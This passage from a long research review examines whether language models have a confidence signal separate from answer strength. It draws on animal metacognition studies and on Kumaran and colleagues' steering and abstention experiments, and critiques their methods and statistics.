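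The researchers then replaced the activations for the answer itself with averages from other trials, which reduced the ratings to the lowest grade. Restoring the original activations at just the line break partly reversed the drop.

The line break might have held a copy of the answer instead of an evaluation of it. To check, the researchers moved the activations there from a low-confidence trial into a high-confidence one without changing the question or answer, and the confidence rating fell. Swapping activations between two high-confidence trials changed the rating much less, so the line break seems to carry confidence that can transfer between unrelated questions.

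They also blocked the flow of information between tokens, using a shorter prompt. When the last token could not use the question and answer, the first token of the rating changed on about 10% of trials, no more than in a control. When the last token could not use the line break, it changed on about 21%. The model therefore seems, at least in part, to retrieve a stored evaluation instead of working one out when asked.

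Six measures of answer strength, based on the probabilities of the answer's tokens, together explained 10% of the variation in the model's confidence ratings, while activations at the line break explained 38%. Intervening at the token from which the model began its answer did not affect the rating. Kumaran and colleagues take these findings as support for a second-order account.

The extra 28 percentage points concern the model's stated confidence and do not show that the rating is more accurate. Average token probability predicted correctness slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.75 against 0.71 for the rating. The evaluation could be separate from the signal that produced the answer and still add little information about whether the answer is right.

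The line break played a similar role in Qwen 2.5 7B and, mostly, in Magistral Small, a reasoning model. Disrupting that position alone had little effect in Magistral. Kumaran and colleagues attribute this to other copies of the confidence information in its written reasoning.

### A decision before the prompt

Kumaran tested whether the equivalent position in Gemma 4, just after the answer and before the abstention prompt, held information about whether the model would later abstain. A decoder trained to predict abstention from this position reached an AUROC of 0.94, while one trained to predict correctness reached only 0.66. The two decoders' directions were almost at right angles. Results for Gemma 3 were similar, with AUROCs of 0.95 and 0.64.

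In Gemma 4, the activity along the decision direction also fell into two clusters. The smaller one contained 15.7% of the trials, close to the 15.3% on which the model then abstained. The model therefore seems to have been close to one of two states on each trial, one that led to committing and one that led to abstaining.

Kumaran thinks this state emerges largely after the model has committed to an answer, because the decoder for abstention reached only 0.68 at the end of the question. But the model had not yet seen the list of options at that point, so the improvement from 0.68 to 0.94 could come from reading them, especially since the later prompt told the model to abstain if none looked clearly correct. Running the decoder after the options but before the answer would separate the two explanations.

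He then tested whether the rating has its own causal influence on abstention. He found one direction by subtracting average activations on low-rated answers from those on high-rated answers, and another by doing the same for the calibrated probability. The two directions partly overlapped, so he removed the shared part:

w_rating,separate = w_rating − (w_rating · u_probability) u_probability

Here w_rating is the direction for the rating, and u_probability is the direction for the calibrated probability, scaled to a length of 1. The similarity between the two directions in the relevant layers was 0.35 to 0.48, where 1 means they are identical. At a similarity of 0.4, the subtraction removes only 16% of the squared length of the rating direction.

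Kumaran took the remaining part of the confidence direction and added it to the model's activity just before the model decided whether to abstain, using 200 questions that had not been used to find the directions. Pushing towards low confidence increased abstention, while pushing towards high confidence reduced it only slightly, perhaps because Gemma 4 rarely abstained to begin with. The separate part of the probability direction also shifted abstention, which is consistent with earlier steering in Gemma 3. Kumaran did not try to separate the two directions in Gemma 3 because their similarity in that model was about 0.80.

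So each direction can influence the decision without the other. This is weaker than the double dissociation in monkeys, where disrupting two areas impaired two different abilities, because here both interventions changed the same behaviour. The result would be stronger if changing one direction altered the ratings but not the answer probabilities, and changing the other did the reverse.

### Recognising a wrong answer

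The best evidence for a second signal that tracks correctness comes from models that check their own answers. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026), Gemma 3 27B answered 7,227 trivia questions without answer options, rated its confidence, judged whether each answer was correct, and then answered again.

The model accepted 98% of its right answers but also 68% of its wrong ones. Since 75.5% of its answers were right, about 84% of the answers it rejected were wrong. To show that checking adds information beyond an answer's probability, researchers would need to compare the error rate among these rejections with the error rate among an equal number of the model's lowest-probability answers.

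Among the wrong answers, token probability did not predict which ones the model would reject (AUROC 0.48), but verbal confidence did (0.74). Kumaran and colleagues conclude that this rules out a first-order account based on token probabilities, and it does show that the model's judgement depends on something other than those probabilities. But every answer in this comparison was wrong, so the result can't show that confidence tracks correctness. Ratings may predict rejection for the same reason they predict abstention.

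Accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2% on the second attempt. The model always chose its most probable next token, so the improvement could not have come from random sampling. When the model replaced a wrong answer, activations after the first answer predicted, with an AUROC of 0.61, whether the new one would be right. Token probability, verbal confidence and the strength of the model's verdict together reached only 0.48.

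This suggests that the model's state after an answer contains some information about the truth that its other signals lack. However, an AUROC of 0.61 is modest. The activations could also partly reflect how easy the question was, since a wrong answer to an easy question may be easier to fix. The control was a decoder at the third token of the question, before the model had read most of it. A decoder at the end of the question would test that explanation better.

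All three studies of verbal confidence and its internal source come from Google DeepMind and have Kumaran as an author. They also share models and methods, so their agreement is less convincing than a replication by another group would be.

### How much information reaches confidence

The ratio meta-d′/d′, which fell when Cai and colleagues disrupted the monkeys' prefrontal cortex, is another way to compare confidence with the information behind a choice. If an observer answers "right" on 84% of trials where the dots move right and 16% of trials where they move left, then

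d′ = z(0.84) − z(0.16) ≈ 1 − (−1) = 2

where z converts a proportion into a distance on the standard normal curve. Suppose the observer reports high confidence on 45% of its correct answers and 22% of its errors. An ideal observer with a d′ of 2 that was highly confident on 45% of its correct answers would be highly confident on only about 6% of its errors. An ideal observer with a d′ of 1 would produce the 45% and 22%. So meta-d′ is 1, and the ratio meta-d′/d′ is 0.5.

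A ratio above 1 would suggest that confidence used information that the choice did not. A ratio below 1 means some information was lost, which could happen with either one signal or two. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) recommends the method for AI systems whenever possible, but notes that recent work has challenged the belief that the ratio does not depend on how well the system does the task or how confident it tends to be.

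The method also needs a choice between two alternatives. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* works around this requirement by asking the model a yes-or-no question about its own answer and comparing how often it says yes after right answers and after wrong ones. This measures sensitivity but doesn't adjust for how well the model does the original task.

*Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) shows what can go wrong when researchers ignore the restriction. Each of four models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, answered 8,000 open-ended factual questions at each of seven temperatures, for 224,000 trials in total. The first version of the paper used the ratio and reported that Mistral had the highest d′ but the lowest efficiency. Cacioli later dropped the ratio because open-ended questions don't involve a choice between two alternatives. The calculation had derived both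 d′ and meta-d′ from the same table of confidence and correctness, which forced the ratio towards 1.

The replacement measures how much confidence reduces uncertainty about correctness:

efficiency = I(correct; confidence) / H(correct)

H is the uncertainty about whether an answer is correct when the confidence is unknown, and I is how much knowing the confidence reduces that uncertainty. If half of the answers are correct, H is 1 bit. If confidence divides them into two equal groups, one 80% correct and the other 20% correct, the remaining uncertainty is 0.72 bits, so I is 0.28 bits and the efficiency is 0.28.

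A second problem was that the automatic scorer often marked right answers as wrong when they appeared inside longer sentences. It missed 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's. After correcting this, Cacioli withdrew the claim that less accurate models had more informative confidence. In the July 2026 version, efficiency ranged from 0.15 for Gemma 2 to 0.30 for the base version of Llama 3. Keeping only the more confident half of the Llama model's answers raised its accuracy from 47.8% to 74.0%.

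These values are still provisional, because 18.4% of the answers that the corrected scorer rejects are right. The study measured confidence as the average log probability of the answer's tokens. It therefore shows that answer strength is informative, and that models differ in how informative it is, but it can't show whether they have a second confidence signal.

Current evidence supports the claim that language models have confidence signals separable from the strength of their answers, but a separable signal does not necessarily track whether those answers are right. For the non-reasoning models that Kumaran tested on multiple-choice questions, the calibrated probability of an answer is generally a better guide to whether it is right than the model's own rating. Evidence of accurate self-monitoring would have to show that, on new questions, the separate signal predicts errors that answer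 strength does not, even after accounting for the questions' difficulty.

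## Testing whether confidence carries over to new tasks

A signal that predicts errors on new questions of a familiar kind may still depend on a feature found only in questions of that kind. For example, a monkey that opts out when two circles are almost the same size may only have learned that such displays rarely lead to food. Having learned this would not help it decide when to opt out of a memory test without circles, but an estimate of its own accuracy should.

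If a monkey that has learned to opt out of hard trials on one task also does so on a new task, that weakens the explanation that it only learned to associate certain cues with opting out, but doesn't rule it out. Some cues, such as the monkey's own hesitation, are common to many tasks.

"Transfer" can mean three things. The behaviour transfers if an animal or model bets or opts out sensibly on a new task. The code transfers if the same neurons, or the same weighted sum of a model's activations, indicate confidence in both tasks. The accuracy of confidence transfers if confidence that separates right answers from wrong ones well on one task also does so on another. A monkey could bet sensibly on a new memory test even if different neurons signalled its confidence there. A code could also carry over but become too noisy to be much use.

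### Carrying a bet from perception to memory

In *Transfer of Metacognitive Skills and Hint Seeking in Monkeys*, Kornell, Son and Terrace (2006) gave a new perceptual task and a memory task to rhesus macaques that had already learned to bet on their answers in perceptual tasks. *Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole?* also describes the memory task, in which a monkey saw six pictures and then had to pick the one it had seen from a set of nine. Before learning whether it was right, the monkey bet on its answer by choosing one of two icons. The high-risk icon won three tokens if the answer was right and lost three if it was wrong, while the low-risk icon always won one. The monkey could exchange tokens for food.

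With these payoffs, the high-risk icon was the better bet only when the monkey's confidence was above 2/3. The monkeys chose it more often after right answers than after wrong ones. Kornell and colleagues report that the skill transferred immediately to both new tasks. The immediate transfer matters because a monkey would need time to learn which memory tests tend to earn rewards.

The monkeys bet after answering, so the low bet didn't have to compete with a weak urge to answer. But a monkey might have based its bet on how slowly it had answered, or learned how to bet from the rewards in the new task. *Beyond stimulus cues and reinforcement signals* (Couchman et al., 2010) addressed the second problem. Monkeys and people did a series of very different tasks and got feedback only after each block of trials, in a rearranged order, so a monkey couldn't tell which answer had earned which reward.

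### Adding an opt-out to one task after another

*Rhesus monkeys generalize metacognitive responding across perceptual and memory tasks* (Brown, 2015) reports a longer series of transfer tests, run in Hampton's laboratory. Twelve monkeys learned to find a circle of a particular size in one corner of a screen, with three identical circles of another size in the other corners. The task had five levels of difficulty. At the hardest, all four circles were the same size, so the monkey could only guess.

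A right answer earned two food pellets and a wrong one led to a time-out. On two thirds of the trials, the monkey could instead decline the test for one pellet. In pellets alone, declining earned more on average than answering whenever the chance of being right was below one half. On the impossible trials that chance was one quarter, so declining earned twice as much as guessing. Eight of the twelve monkeys learned to decline the hardest tests at least 30% more often than the easiest.

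Brown then taught these monkeys further tasks without the option to decline. Once a monkey was doing well on the easiest trials, Brown added the option and analysed only the first session that included it. The table shows the results in the order of testing. Numbers in brackets are p-values for differences that were not statistically significant.

| New task | Monkeys | Declining varied with difficulty | Declined the hardest tests more than the easiest | More accurate on tests they chose than on tests they had to take |
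|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of squares | 8 | No (0.08) | No (0.13) | No (0.09) |
| Length of arcs | 7 | No (0.06) | Yes | No (0.22) |
| Rotation of dot patterns | 7 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Memory, with the test in view | 7 | Yes | Yes | No (0.06) |
| Memory, before the test appeared | 6 | Yes | No (0.06) | No (0.12) |

The failure on the brightness task is ambiguous. Two monkeys declined every test they could, and the group declined 69% of the time, compared with 40% on the original size task. Among the other six, how often they declined did vary with difficulty. With so few animals, the difference between a p-value of 0.06 and one below 0.05 also means little. The overall trend is more informative, and suggests that the monkeys got better at transferring the decline response after using it in several tasks. Brown suggests that they may have become more skilled at using it, taken it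 to have a broader meaning, or stopped being surprised to see it in new places.

In the memory tasks, the monkey saw a picture and had to pick it out of four after a delay of 0.2 to 48 seconds. Because the same four pictures appeared on every trial, the display didn't distinguish easy tests from hard ones. In the final version, the monkey had to accept or decline the test before the four pictures appeared, so it couldn't use its own wavering between them as a cue.

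But the monkeys could still have used the length of the delay. They had completed at least 20 sessions of the memory task before they could decline a test, which was long enough to learn that long delays led to food less often. The original size task raises a similar doubt because these monkeys, unlike Kiani and Shadlen's, were no more accurate at any given level of difficulty on the tests they chose than on those they had to take. Brown suggests that the differences between levels were much more obvious to the monkeys than any variation within a level. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that the monkeys carried over a response to difficulty than that they carried over confidence in a particular answer.

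A later experiment from the same laboratory gave monkeys fewer visible cues to a test's difficulty. Templer, Brown and Hampton (2018), in *Rhesus monkeys metacognitively monitor memories of the order of events*, showed six monkeys a series of five pictures, then asked which of two had come earlier. The question is easier when more pictures came between the two. Each series came from a set of 6,000 pictures, so a monkey couldn't recognise a hard pair by sight. The monkeys still declined hard pairs more often, and were more accurate on tests they chose than on tests they had to take.

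Hesitation does not explain the monkeys' choices well either. They took about 1.57 seconds to decline a test and 1.37 seconds to accept one. The number of pictures in between significantly changed how often they declined, but not these times. However, all six monkeys had taken part in earlier metacognition experiments and had just practised declining on another memory test. Hampton (2019) judges that monkeys' metacognitive skill generalises at least weakly, which seems a fair reading of these results.

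A monkey that failed to transfer its response might still have a good estimate of its own accuracy. Animals often fail to apply what they have learned to a new problem. *Transfer of the Nonmatch-to-Goal rule in Monkeys across Cognitive Domains* gives the example of a capuchin that solved a puzzle containing a trap but could not solve it after experimenters turned the trap round. A monkey might similarly fail to realise that the decline button works the same way in a new task.

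### Whether the code and its accuracy also transfer

Behaviour alone can't show whether the brain represents confidence the same way across tasks. Masset, Ott and colleagues (2020), in *Behavior- And Modality-General Representation of Confidence in Orbitofrontal Cortex*, argue that a confidence signal has to be abstract to support metacognition, meaning that it should arise whatever the source of the information and inform more than one kind of behaviour. The neurons they recorded in rats met both conditions. The same cells signalled confidence in decisions about smells and sounds, and their activity predicted both how long the rats waited and their later choices.

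This is the best animal evidence that different tasks can share a code. However, the rats could already do both tasks, so the recordings don't show what happens when a rat faces a task for the first time. Both tasks also involved waiting for a reward after a choice, so a neuron that tracked the chance of reward would generalise just as one that tracked confidence would.

*Rats employ a task general strategy to report calibrated confidence during learning* (Christensen, Ott and colleagues, 2022) examined confidence while rats were still learning which response went with which stimulus. This is a useful test because a rat's chance of being right changes as it learns, so a fixed link between a stimulus and a level of confidence would soon be wrong. The study compared the rats with a model that calculated calibrated confidence by statistical inference, and concluded that the rats' strategy was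 not specific to one task. It is a conference abstract, so it is weaker support than the orbitofrontal recordings.

The accuracy of confidence may transfer less well. Cai and colleagues tested four monkeys for 20 days on a perceptual task and 20 days on a memory task, using pictures from the same pool. In the perceptual task, the monkey chose between two pictures that differed in resolution. In the memory task, it watched a four-second video clip and chose which of two frames had come earlier. In both tasks, all four monkeys waited longer for a reward when they were right. Their daily accuracy on the two tasks correlated at 0.27, but daily metacognitive efficiency, the ratio meta-d′/d′, correlated at only 0.11, which was not statistically significant.

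Cai and colleagues conclude that metacognition in macaques is highly specific to the kind of task. That seems too strong. If we treat the 80 pairs of daily scores as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.11 to 0.33, so a moderate relationship is still possible. Noise in the daily scores would also hide a real relationship:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability in task 1 × reliability in task 2)

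If the true correlation were 0.5 and each daily score had a reliability of only 0.4, the observed correlation would be 0.2. The researchers also measured the gap between each monkey's efficiency on the two tasks. When they accounted for which task had the higher efficiency, only two of the four monkeys individually had a gap that differed significantly from chance.

People seem to have both shared and task-specific confidence signals. Morales, Lau and Fleming (2018) scanned people's brains while they judged their own performance on perceptual and memory tasks. Some activity along the midline of the brain predicted confidence in both tasks, while patterns in the anterior prefrontal cortex were specific to one task. Steyvers and Peters cite this study as a reason to look for the same mixture in language models. A brain or a model could use a shared signal for rough decisions and refine it with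 task-specific information.

### Freezing a readout and testing it elsewhere

Researchers can directly test whether a language model's code for confidence carries over to new tasks. They fit a readout, a weighted sum of the model's activations, on one task and use it unchanged on another.

1. Fit the readout on part of the original task and check it on the rest. Choose the layer, the token position, the constant for temperature scaling and the threshold for opting out at this stage too.
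2. Freeze all these choices before looking at any results from the new tasks.
3. Change one aspect of the task at a time. For example, move from questions about geography to questions about medicine, then from multiple choice to free answers, then from text to images. A final test can change all three.
4. Train another readout on each new task, and test it on questions it has not seen. This estimates how much information about correctness a readout of that kind could find there.
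5. Train a baseline on each new task that uses only surface features, such as topic, question length, answer length and the number of options.
6. Compare the AUROC of the frozen readout with the AUROCs of the other two. Then check separately whether the frozen constant still gives calibrated probabilities and whether the frozen threshold still makes sense.

The answer-logit difference needs no fitted weights, so only its constant and threshold have to be frozen. For a readout, a rough measure of how much transferred is

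share transferred = (A_frozen − A_surface) / (A_new − A_surface)

where A_frozen is the AUROC of the frozen readout on the new task, A_new that of the readout trained there, and A_surface that of the surface baseline. The numbers in this table are invented to show the possible outcomes. In every case, the readout had an AUROC of 0.82 on its original task.

| Invented case | Frozen readout | Readout trained on the new task | Surface baseline | Share transferred |
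|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full transfer | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 95% |
| Partial transfer | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 50% |
| No transfer of the code | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0% |
| Nothing to transfer | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.60 | Not meaningful |

The frozen readout is equally poor in the last two cases, so a judge needs the readout trained on the new task in step 4 to tell them apart. When that readout reaches 0.80, the activations contain information about correctness that the frozen readout misses. The model may represent confidence differently on the new task, or the frozen readout may have relied on something specific to its original task. When the new readout reaches only 0.61, the activations seem to contain little information about correctness beyond the surface features, at least in a form that a simple readout can find.

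The frozen readout might also beat the surface baseline partly because it captures the same features in a better form, so researchers should check whether combining the readout with those features works better than using the features alone.

Partial transfer is easy to misread if the test on the new task is small. With 500 right and 500 wrong answers, an AUROC of 0.70 has a standard error of about 0.016, so the true value is clearly above 0.60. With 50 of each, the standard error is about 0.05, and the true value could plausibly be close to 0.60 or to 0.80.

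A readout can rank answers equally well on a new task and still be miscalibrated there. Suppose a readout is well calibrated on trivia, and the model answers only when the readout gives a confidence of at least 0.75. On medical questions, the readout ranks answers just as well, with the same AUROC, but gives each one 0.15 too much confidence. Answers at the threshold are then right only 60% of the time. Users could keep the readout, but they would need medical questions with known answers to set a new threshold.

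Brown's monkeys transferred their response reliably only after using it in several tasks, so expecting a readout to generalise from one task may be too demanding. For a fairer test, researchers could train a readout on all but one of several tasks, test it on the remaining task, and repeat this until they had left out each task once. If these readouts generalised and those trained on a single task did not, the model would probably have a common signal that is hard to separate from the peculiarities of any one task.

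### What has carried over in language models

Kadavath and colleagues (2022) tested transfer by training language models to predict, before answering a question, whether their answer would be correct. The predictions partly carried over to new kinds of task but were poorly calibrated there. This is evidence that the signal generalises to some extent, but a threshold set on one task may be unreliable on another.

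In Kumaran and colleagues' experiments, the answer-logit difference transferred unevenly between tasks. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the folded X appeared on both the contrast task and the city-population task, but the signal separated right answers from wrong ones much less well on the city task. Part of this drop comes from the wide range of difficulty in the contrast trials, from nearly impossible to very easy, which made right and wrong answers easier to separate. Even so, an AUROC from one task can't serve as an estimate for another.

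The experiment that swapped activations between unrelated questions in Gemma 3 27B comes closer to testing the internal code. But all the questions were trivia with the same layout, so the result can't show whether the signal would work for mathematics or pictures.

Answer probability also carries over between similar sets of questions. In the first version of his study, Cacioli sorted four models' answers into quarters by average token log probability. Every model's accuracy rose from each quarter to the next on both of his factual question sets, TriviaQA and Natural Questions. For Gemma 2 on TriviaQA, it rose from 31% in the lowest quarter to 86% in the highest. He later corrected the scorer, so these percentages are approximate. He also set the boundaries between quarters separately for each question set, so the study did not test whether a fixed threshold would carry over.

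The evidence is less encouraging for specialised subjects. Steyvers and Peters cite Griot and colleagues (2025), who found that language models failed to recognise the limits of their knowledge in medical reasoning. The first version of Cacioli's paper reported that each model had a different weakest subject, but it used the ratio meta-d′/d′, which he later dropped. Anyone who claims that a model can gauge its own uncertainty should therefore name the tasks it was tested on, especially if people will rely on the model for medical or legal advice.

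Testing on new tasks is more important when a model has been trained to express its confidence. Steyvers and Peters describe how researchers improved a model's stated confidence by rewarding it for accurately conveying its uncertainty to a listener. Such training could teach a model to report a general uncertainty signal, or only which kinds of questions call for a cautious tone. Either would improve its results on the training tasks, so researchers need other tasks to distinguish between them.

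### What counts as a new task for a model

Language models learn from so much text that it is hard to find anything completely new to them. A question about a minor award may have appeared in the training data with its answer. Even if it didn't, the model has probably seen thousands of quizzes, exam papers and discussions of which questions people find hard. It could have learned from these a separate cautious response for each type of question. Enough of these responses would look like one general ability.

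One reply is that the animal experiments didn't require complete novelty either. Brown's monkeys had a year's experience of computer tests, and they learned each new discrimination before the option to decline appeared. Six of the twelve had also taken part in a different metacognition task. The new element was the combination of a familiar test with a familiar way of avoiding it. By this standard, a task can be new to a frozen readout even if the model has seen similar questions before, because nobody used answers from that task to fit the readout. A pass then supports the claim that the model represents confidence in a common way across tasks, but it doesn't show how the model came to do so.

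Researchers can also make the items new, for example by generating random images or by putting invented facts in the prompt and asking about those. But the type of task may still be familiar. A model that has never seen these images might still have learned that small differences in contrast are hard to judge.

In a stricter test, researchers could invent a set of symbols and a rule for sorting them into two categories, give the model a few examples, and vary how close each new symbol is to the boundary between the categories. The model couldn't have learned from its training which of these symbols it tends to get wrong. If a readout trained on trivia predicted the model's errors, even among symbols equally close to the boundary, learned responses to particular subjects would be a poor explanation for its success.

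Some developers publish their training data, so researchers can search it for items that resemble the test. Searching works well for exact copies but less well for paraphrases or tasks with the same structure. Researchers can't search the data of models whose training data is private, so they may not know whether the developer trained the model to express caution on similar tasks. For those models, the best evidence of transfer is a confidence signal that predicts errors on newly created tasks better than a strong predictor given only the questions.

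## Testing whether confidence controls what the system does

A signal can predict a model's errors on every task tested without influencing what the model does. Similarly, a car's speedometer helps predict when the car will arrive, but moving the needle won't make the car go faster. To find out whether a model acts on its confidence, researchers have to change the confidence and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

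The claim that a model uses its confidence can mean three things, from weakest to strongest. The first is that the signal predicts behaviour, for example that the model abstains more often when the signal is low. The second is that changing the signal changes the behaviour. The third is that the intervention changes the model's estimate of being right, and that this new estimate leads the model to answer or abstain. An intervention that only stopped a model from producing the words "I don't know" would make it abstain less often without affecting its confidence.

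Kiani and Shadlen's LIP recordings show only that the neurons' activity correlated with the monkeys' bets, because the experimenters observed that activity without changing it. Electric current in the visual cortex changed monkeys' bets, but it also changed their choices. A better benchmark is an intervention that disrupts confidence-guided behaviour without changing the choices.

### Silencing orbitofrontal cortex in waiting rats

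In *Orbitofrontal Cortex Is Required for Optimal Waiting Based on Decision Confidence*, Lak, Costa and colleagues (2014) trained ten rats to sort odour mixtures and then wait between half a second and eight seconds for water. After a wrong choice, the rats got no water and no signal that they had made a mistake. On 10% to 15% of trials, the researchers withheld the water after a correct choice to measure how long the rat would wait.

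They worked out how long an ideal rat should wait. The longer it goes without water, the more likely it is that it chose wrongly, and at some point it would do better to start a new trial. That point comes at

waiting time = τ × ln [ C / (1 − C) × (1 − kτ) / (kτ) ]

where C is the rat's confidence, τ describes the spread of the reward delays (1.5 seconds here), and k is the rate of reward the rat could expect if it left. If k is 0.1 rewards per second, the rat should wait 3.2 seconds at a confidence of 0.6 and 5.9 seconds at 0.9.

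To compare real rats with this ideal, Lak and colleagues estimated the noise in each rat's judgements from its choices and fitted k to its waiting times. The model then matched two patterns in the behaviour. Rats were more accurate when they waited longer, and their waiting times formed the folded X. The time they spent sniffing hardly changed with the mixture's difficulty, so they probably weren't judging their confidence by how long they took to choose.

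Silencing orbitofrontal cortex disrupted the confidence-guided waiting but did not make the choices less accurate, as Costa also reported. Costa is also an author of this paper, so the two reports should count as one line of evidence.

The result supports the claim that changing activity in this area changes behaviour. It is harder to establish that it does so through confidence, because orbitofrontal cortex also affects patience. According to *Serotonergic projections to the orbitofrontal and medial prefrontal cortices differentially modulate waiting for future rewards*, stimulating the fibres that release serotonin there makes animals wait longer. The formula helps to separate the two explanations. If a rat became less patient and k doubled to 0.2, its waits would fall to 1.9 and 4.6 seconds. Both would be 1.3 seconds shorter, so the difference between confident and unconfident trials would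 not change. Losing information about confidence would shrink that difference. Impatience alone therefore can't explain a weaker link between waiting and accuracy.

Random lapses could weaken the link between a rat's waiting time and its accuracy even if its confidence signal was intact. If a silenced rat left at a random moment on half of its trials, for example, the link would be about half as strong. In *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to context-dependent timing under ambiguity*, Marmur, Rajabi and colleagues (2026) changed how reliably a sound predicted reward from one block of trials to the next. Mice waited longer before responding when the sound was less reliable. Silencing orbitofrontal cortex weakened this adjustment, and in the researchers' model, more frequent lapses accounted for part of the change. Because the mice were adjusting to the reliability of a cue rather than the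 quality of a choice they had just made, orbitofrontal cortex may help to turn several kinds of uncertainty into waiting times, including confidence in a choice.

### When language models abstain

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran and colleagues used a four-phase experiment to look for all three kinds of evidence in language models. In the first phase, which measured confidence, models answered 1,000 four-option questions and could not abstain. GPT-4o got 63.7% right. In the second phase, models got the same questions but could abstain, and GPT-4o did so on 56.6% of them.

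Confidence in the first phase predicted abstention in the second. An increase of 0.1 in the calibrated probability of the chosen answer cut the odds of abstaining by about 39%. Confidence had roughly ten times as large an effect as the question's difficulty, its wording and topic, or how easily a Wikipedia search found relevant text.

Kumaran and colleagues estimate that GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain at a confidence of about 77%, although nobody had given it a threshold. This estimate is rough. Their regression with all the predictors gives a similar figure, but their coefficients for confidence alone give 2.746 / 4.871, or 56%. The switch from abstaining to answering was also gradual, and much of the variation in abstention remained unexplained.

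Abstaining improved GPT-4o's accuracy only slightly. The model withheld more than half of its answers, but its accuracy on the questions it still answered was 69.1%, about five points higher than without abstaining. If its preferred answers had stayed the same, about 60% of those it withheld would have been right.

The other two phases were interventions. In the fourth, the prompt included an instruction to abstain if confidence was below a stated threshold, which ranged from 0% to 100%. Models abstained more as the threshold rose, and their confidence from the first phase still predicted which questions they would abstain on. But GPT-4o did not apply the thresholds as written. When it was 80% confident, it should have answered at any threshold below 80%, but it already abstained half the time at a threshold of about 46%.

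The wording of the prompt greatly affected how often Gemma 3 27B abstained. With GPT-4o's prompt, it abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers tried 20 paraphrases and used one that made Gemma abstain on every question at a threshold of 100%. They left Llama 3.1 70B out of the analysis because it abstained on only 4% of questions in the second phase. The results therefore show how confidence relates to abstention only in models that abstain often enough to study. A judge can't assume that another model, or even the same model with another prompt, will act on its confidence.

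### Steering confidence up and down

The third phase used activation steering, which means adding a chosen direction to a model's internal activity to see how its behaviour changes. To find a direction in Gemma 3 27B, Kumaran and colleagues took questions that the model had answered correctly when it could have abstained. For each one they calculated a margin:

margin = probability of the best answer − probability of abstaining

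The researchers averaged the model's activations on 25 high-margin questions and on 25 low-margin questions, and used the difference between the two averages as a direction. They added this direction to the model's activations, or subtracted it from them, while the model worked on 500 other questions.

Without steering, Gemma abstained on about 28% of these questions. The strongest push towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest push towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%. This is good evidence that something along this direction influences abstention, but it is less clear whether that something is confidence. The direction came partly from the probability of abstaining, which averaged 0.12 in the high-margin group and 0.27 in the low-margin group. Adding the direction may therefore make Gemma less likely to abstain without making it more confident.

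The researchers tried to separate these possibilities with a mediation analysis, which divides the effect of an intervention among the routes it might take. One route was a shift of probability from abstaining to the best answer, which they call confidence redistribution. The other was a change of policy, meaning that the model became more or less likely to abstain at the same level of confidence in its best answer. They attribute 67.1% of the effect to redistribution and 26.2% to policy. These are not slices of a whole, since a sizeable direct effect remained as well and the three parts add up to more than the total. (The researchers put this down to the non-linear statistics.)

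The analysis can't answer the objection, because its measure of redistribution also includes the probability of abstaining. Gemma always gave its most probable option, so it abstained exactly when abstaining was more probable than any of the answers. Any intervention that reduced abstention had to shift probability in the direction the analysis counts as redistribution.

Suppose, for example, that the four answers have logits of 2, 1, 0 and 0, and abstaining has a logit of 2.5. An intervention could lower the logit for abstaining by 1, leaving the answers' logits unchanged, or raise the logit for the best answer by 1.

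| | Probability of abstaining | Probability of best answer | Best answer's share among the four answers | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.61 | Abstains |
| Abstaining made less attractive | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.61 | Answers |
| Best answer made stronger | 0.33 | 0.54 | 0.81 | Answers |

The analysis would give similar redistribution values in both cases, 0.37 and 0.41. Only the best answer's share among the four answers distinguishes them. Kumaran and colleagues exclude the abstain option in this way when comparing confidence between the first two phases, but not in the mediation analysis.

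Some features of the experiment count against the objection. The model had answered all 50 questions used to compute the direction, so the direction doesn't simply contrast answering with abstaining. Most of the difference in margin came from the best answer, whose average probability was 0.64 in one group and 0.29 in the other. The researchers also balanced the option numbers that the model had chosen, and the share attributed to redistribution stayed at about 71% when they controlled for difficulty. They took the direction from prompts that allowed abstention, and defend this choice by arguing that a direction should come from the setting in which researchers will use it.

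In Kumaran's later experiment on Gemma 4, steering along the separate directions for confidence ratings and answer probabilities each changed how often the model abstained, which further supports the view that confidence controls abstention. But the ratings may partly reflect a readiness to commit to an answer, so steering along their direction could change that readiness rather than the model's estimate of being right.

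Kumaran and colleagues do not report two controls that would have been more direct: steering with random directions of the same size, and steering on prompts without an abstain option. Steering with random directions would show how easily any disturbance changes abstention. Removing the abstain option would show whether the original direction makes the model favour its best answer more strongly over the other three.

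Abstention also seems to depend on something besides the confidence the researchers measured. Gemma's activations just before its answer in the first phase predicted whether it would abstain in the second, with an AUROC of 0.77 even after the researchers accounted for calibrated probability and verbal confidence. They don't know what this extra information is. It doesn't seem to be information about which answers are right, because a decoder trained to detect correctness from the same activations did not improve the prediction of abstention.

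The experiment supports the claim that changing the model's internal activity changes how often it abstains. It is plausible that this happens through confidence, but the 67.1% figure is weak evidence that it does.

Steering also shows that this kind of control may do little for accuracy. Under the strongest push towards low confidence, Gemma answered 33.5% of the questions, and 59.2% of those answers were right. Under the strongest push towards high confidence, it answered 93%, and 53.7% were right. If the push didn't change its preferred answers, the extra answers it gave when pushed towards high confidence were right about 51% of the time, so the push towards low confidence had made it withhold answers nearly as accurate as those it gave.

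### Good ranking with a bad threshold

A model can withhold the answers that are more likely to be wrong and still withhold far too many. In *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, Kumaran and colleagues found that Qwen 2.5 7B abstained on 87.7% of contrast trials, even though its instructions set a 60% threshold. The answers it gave were right 99.95% of the time, but 91.2% of the answers it withheld were also right.

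Almost none of the committed answers were wrong, so the ranking was good. Committing only on the easiest images doesn't seem to fully explain this. The answer-logit difference predicted abstention with an AUROC of 0.840, compared with 0.796 for the strength of the evidence, and using both raised it only to 0.843. Among images of similar difficulty, the model was more likely to abstain when the logit difference was small.

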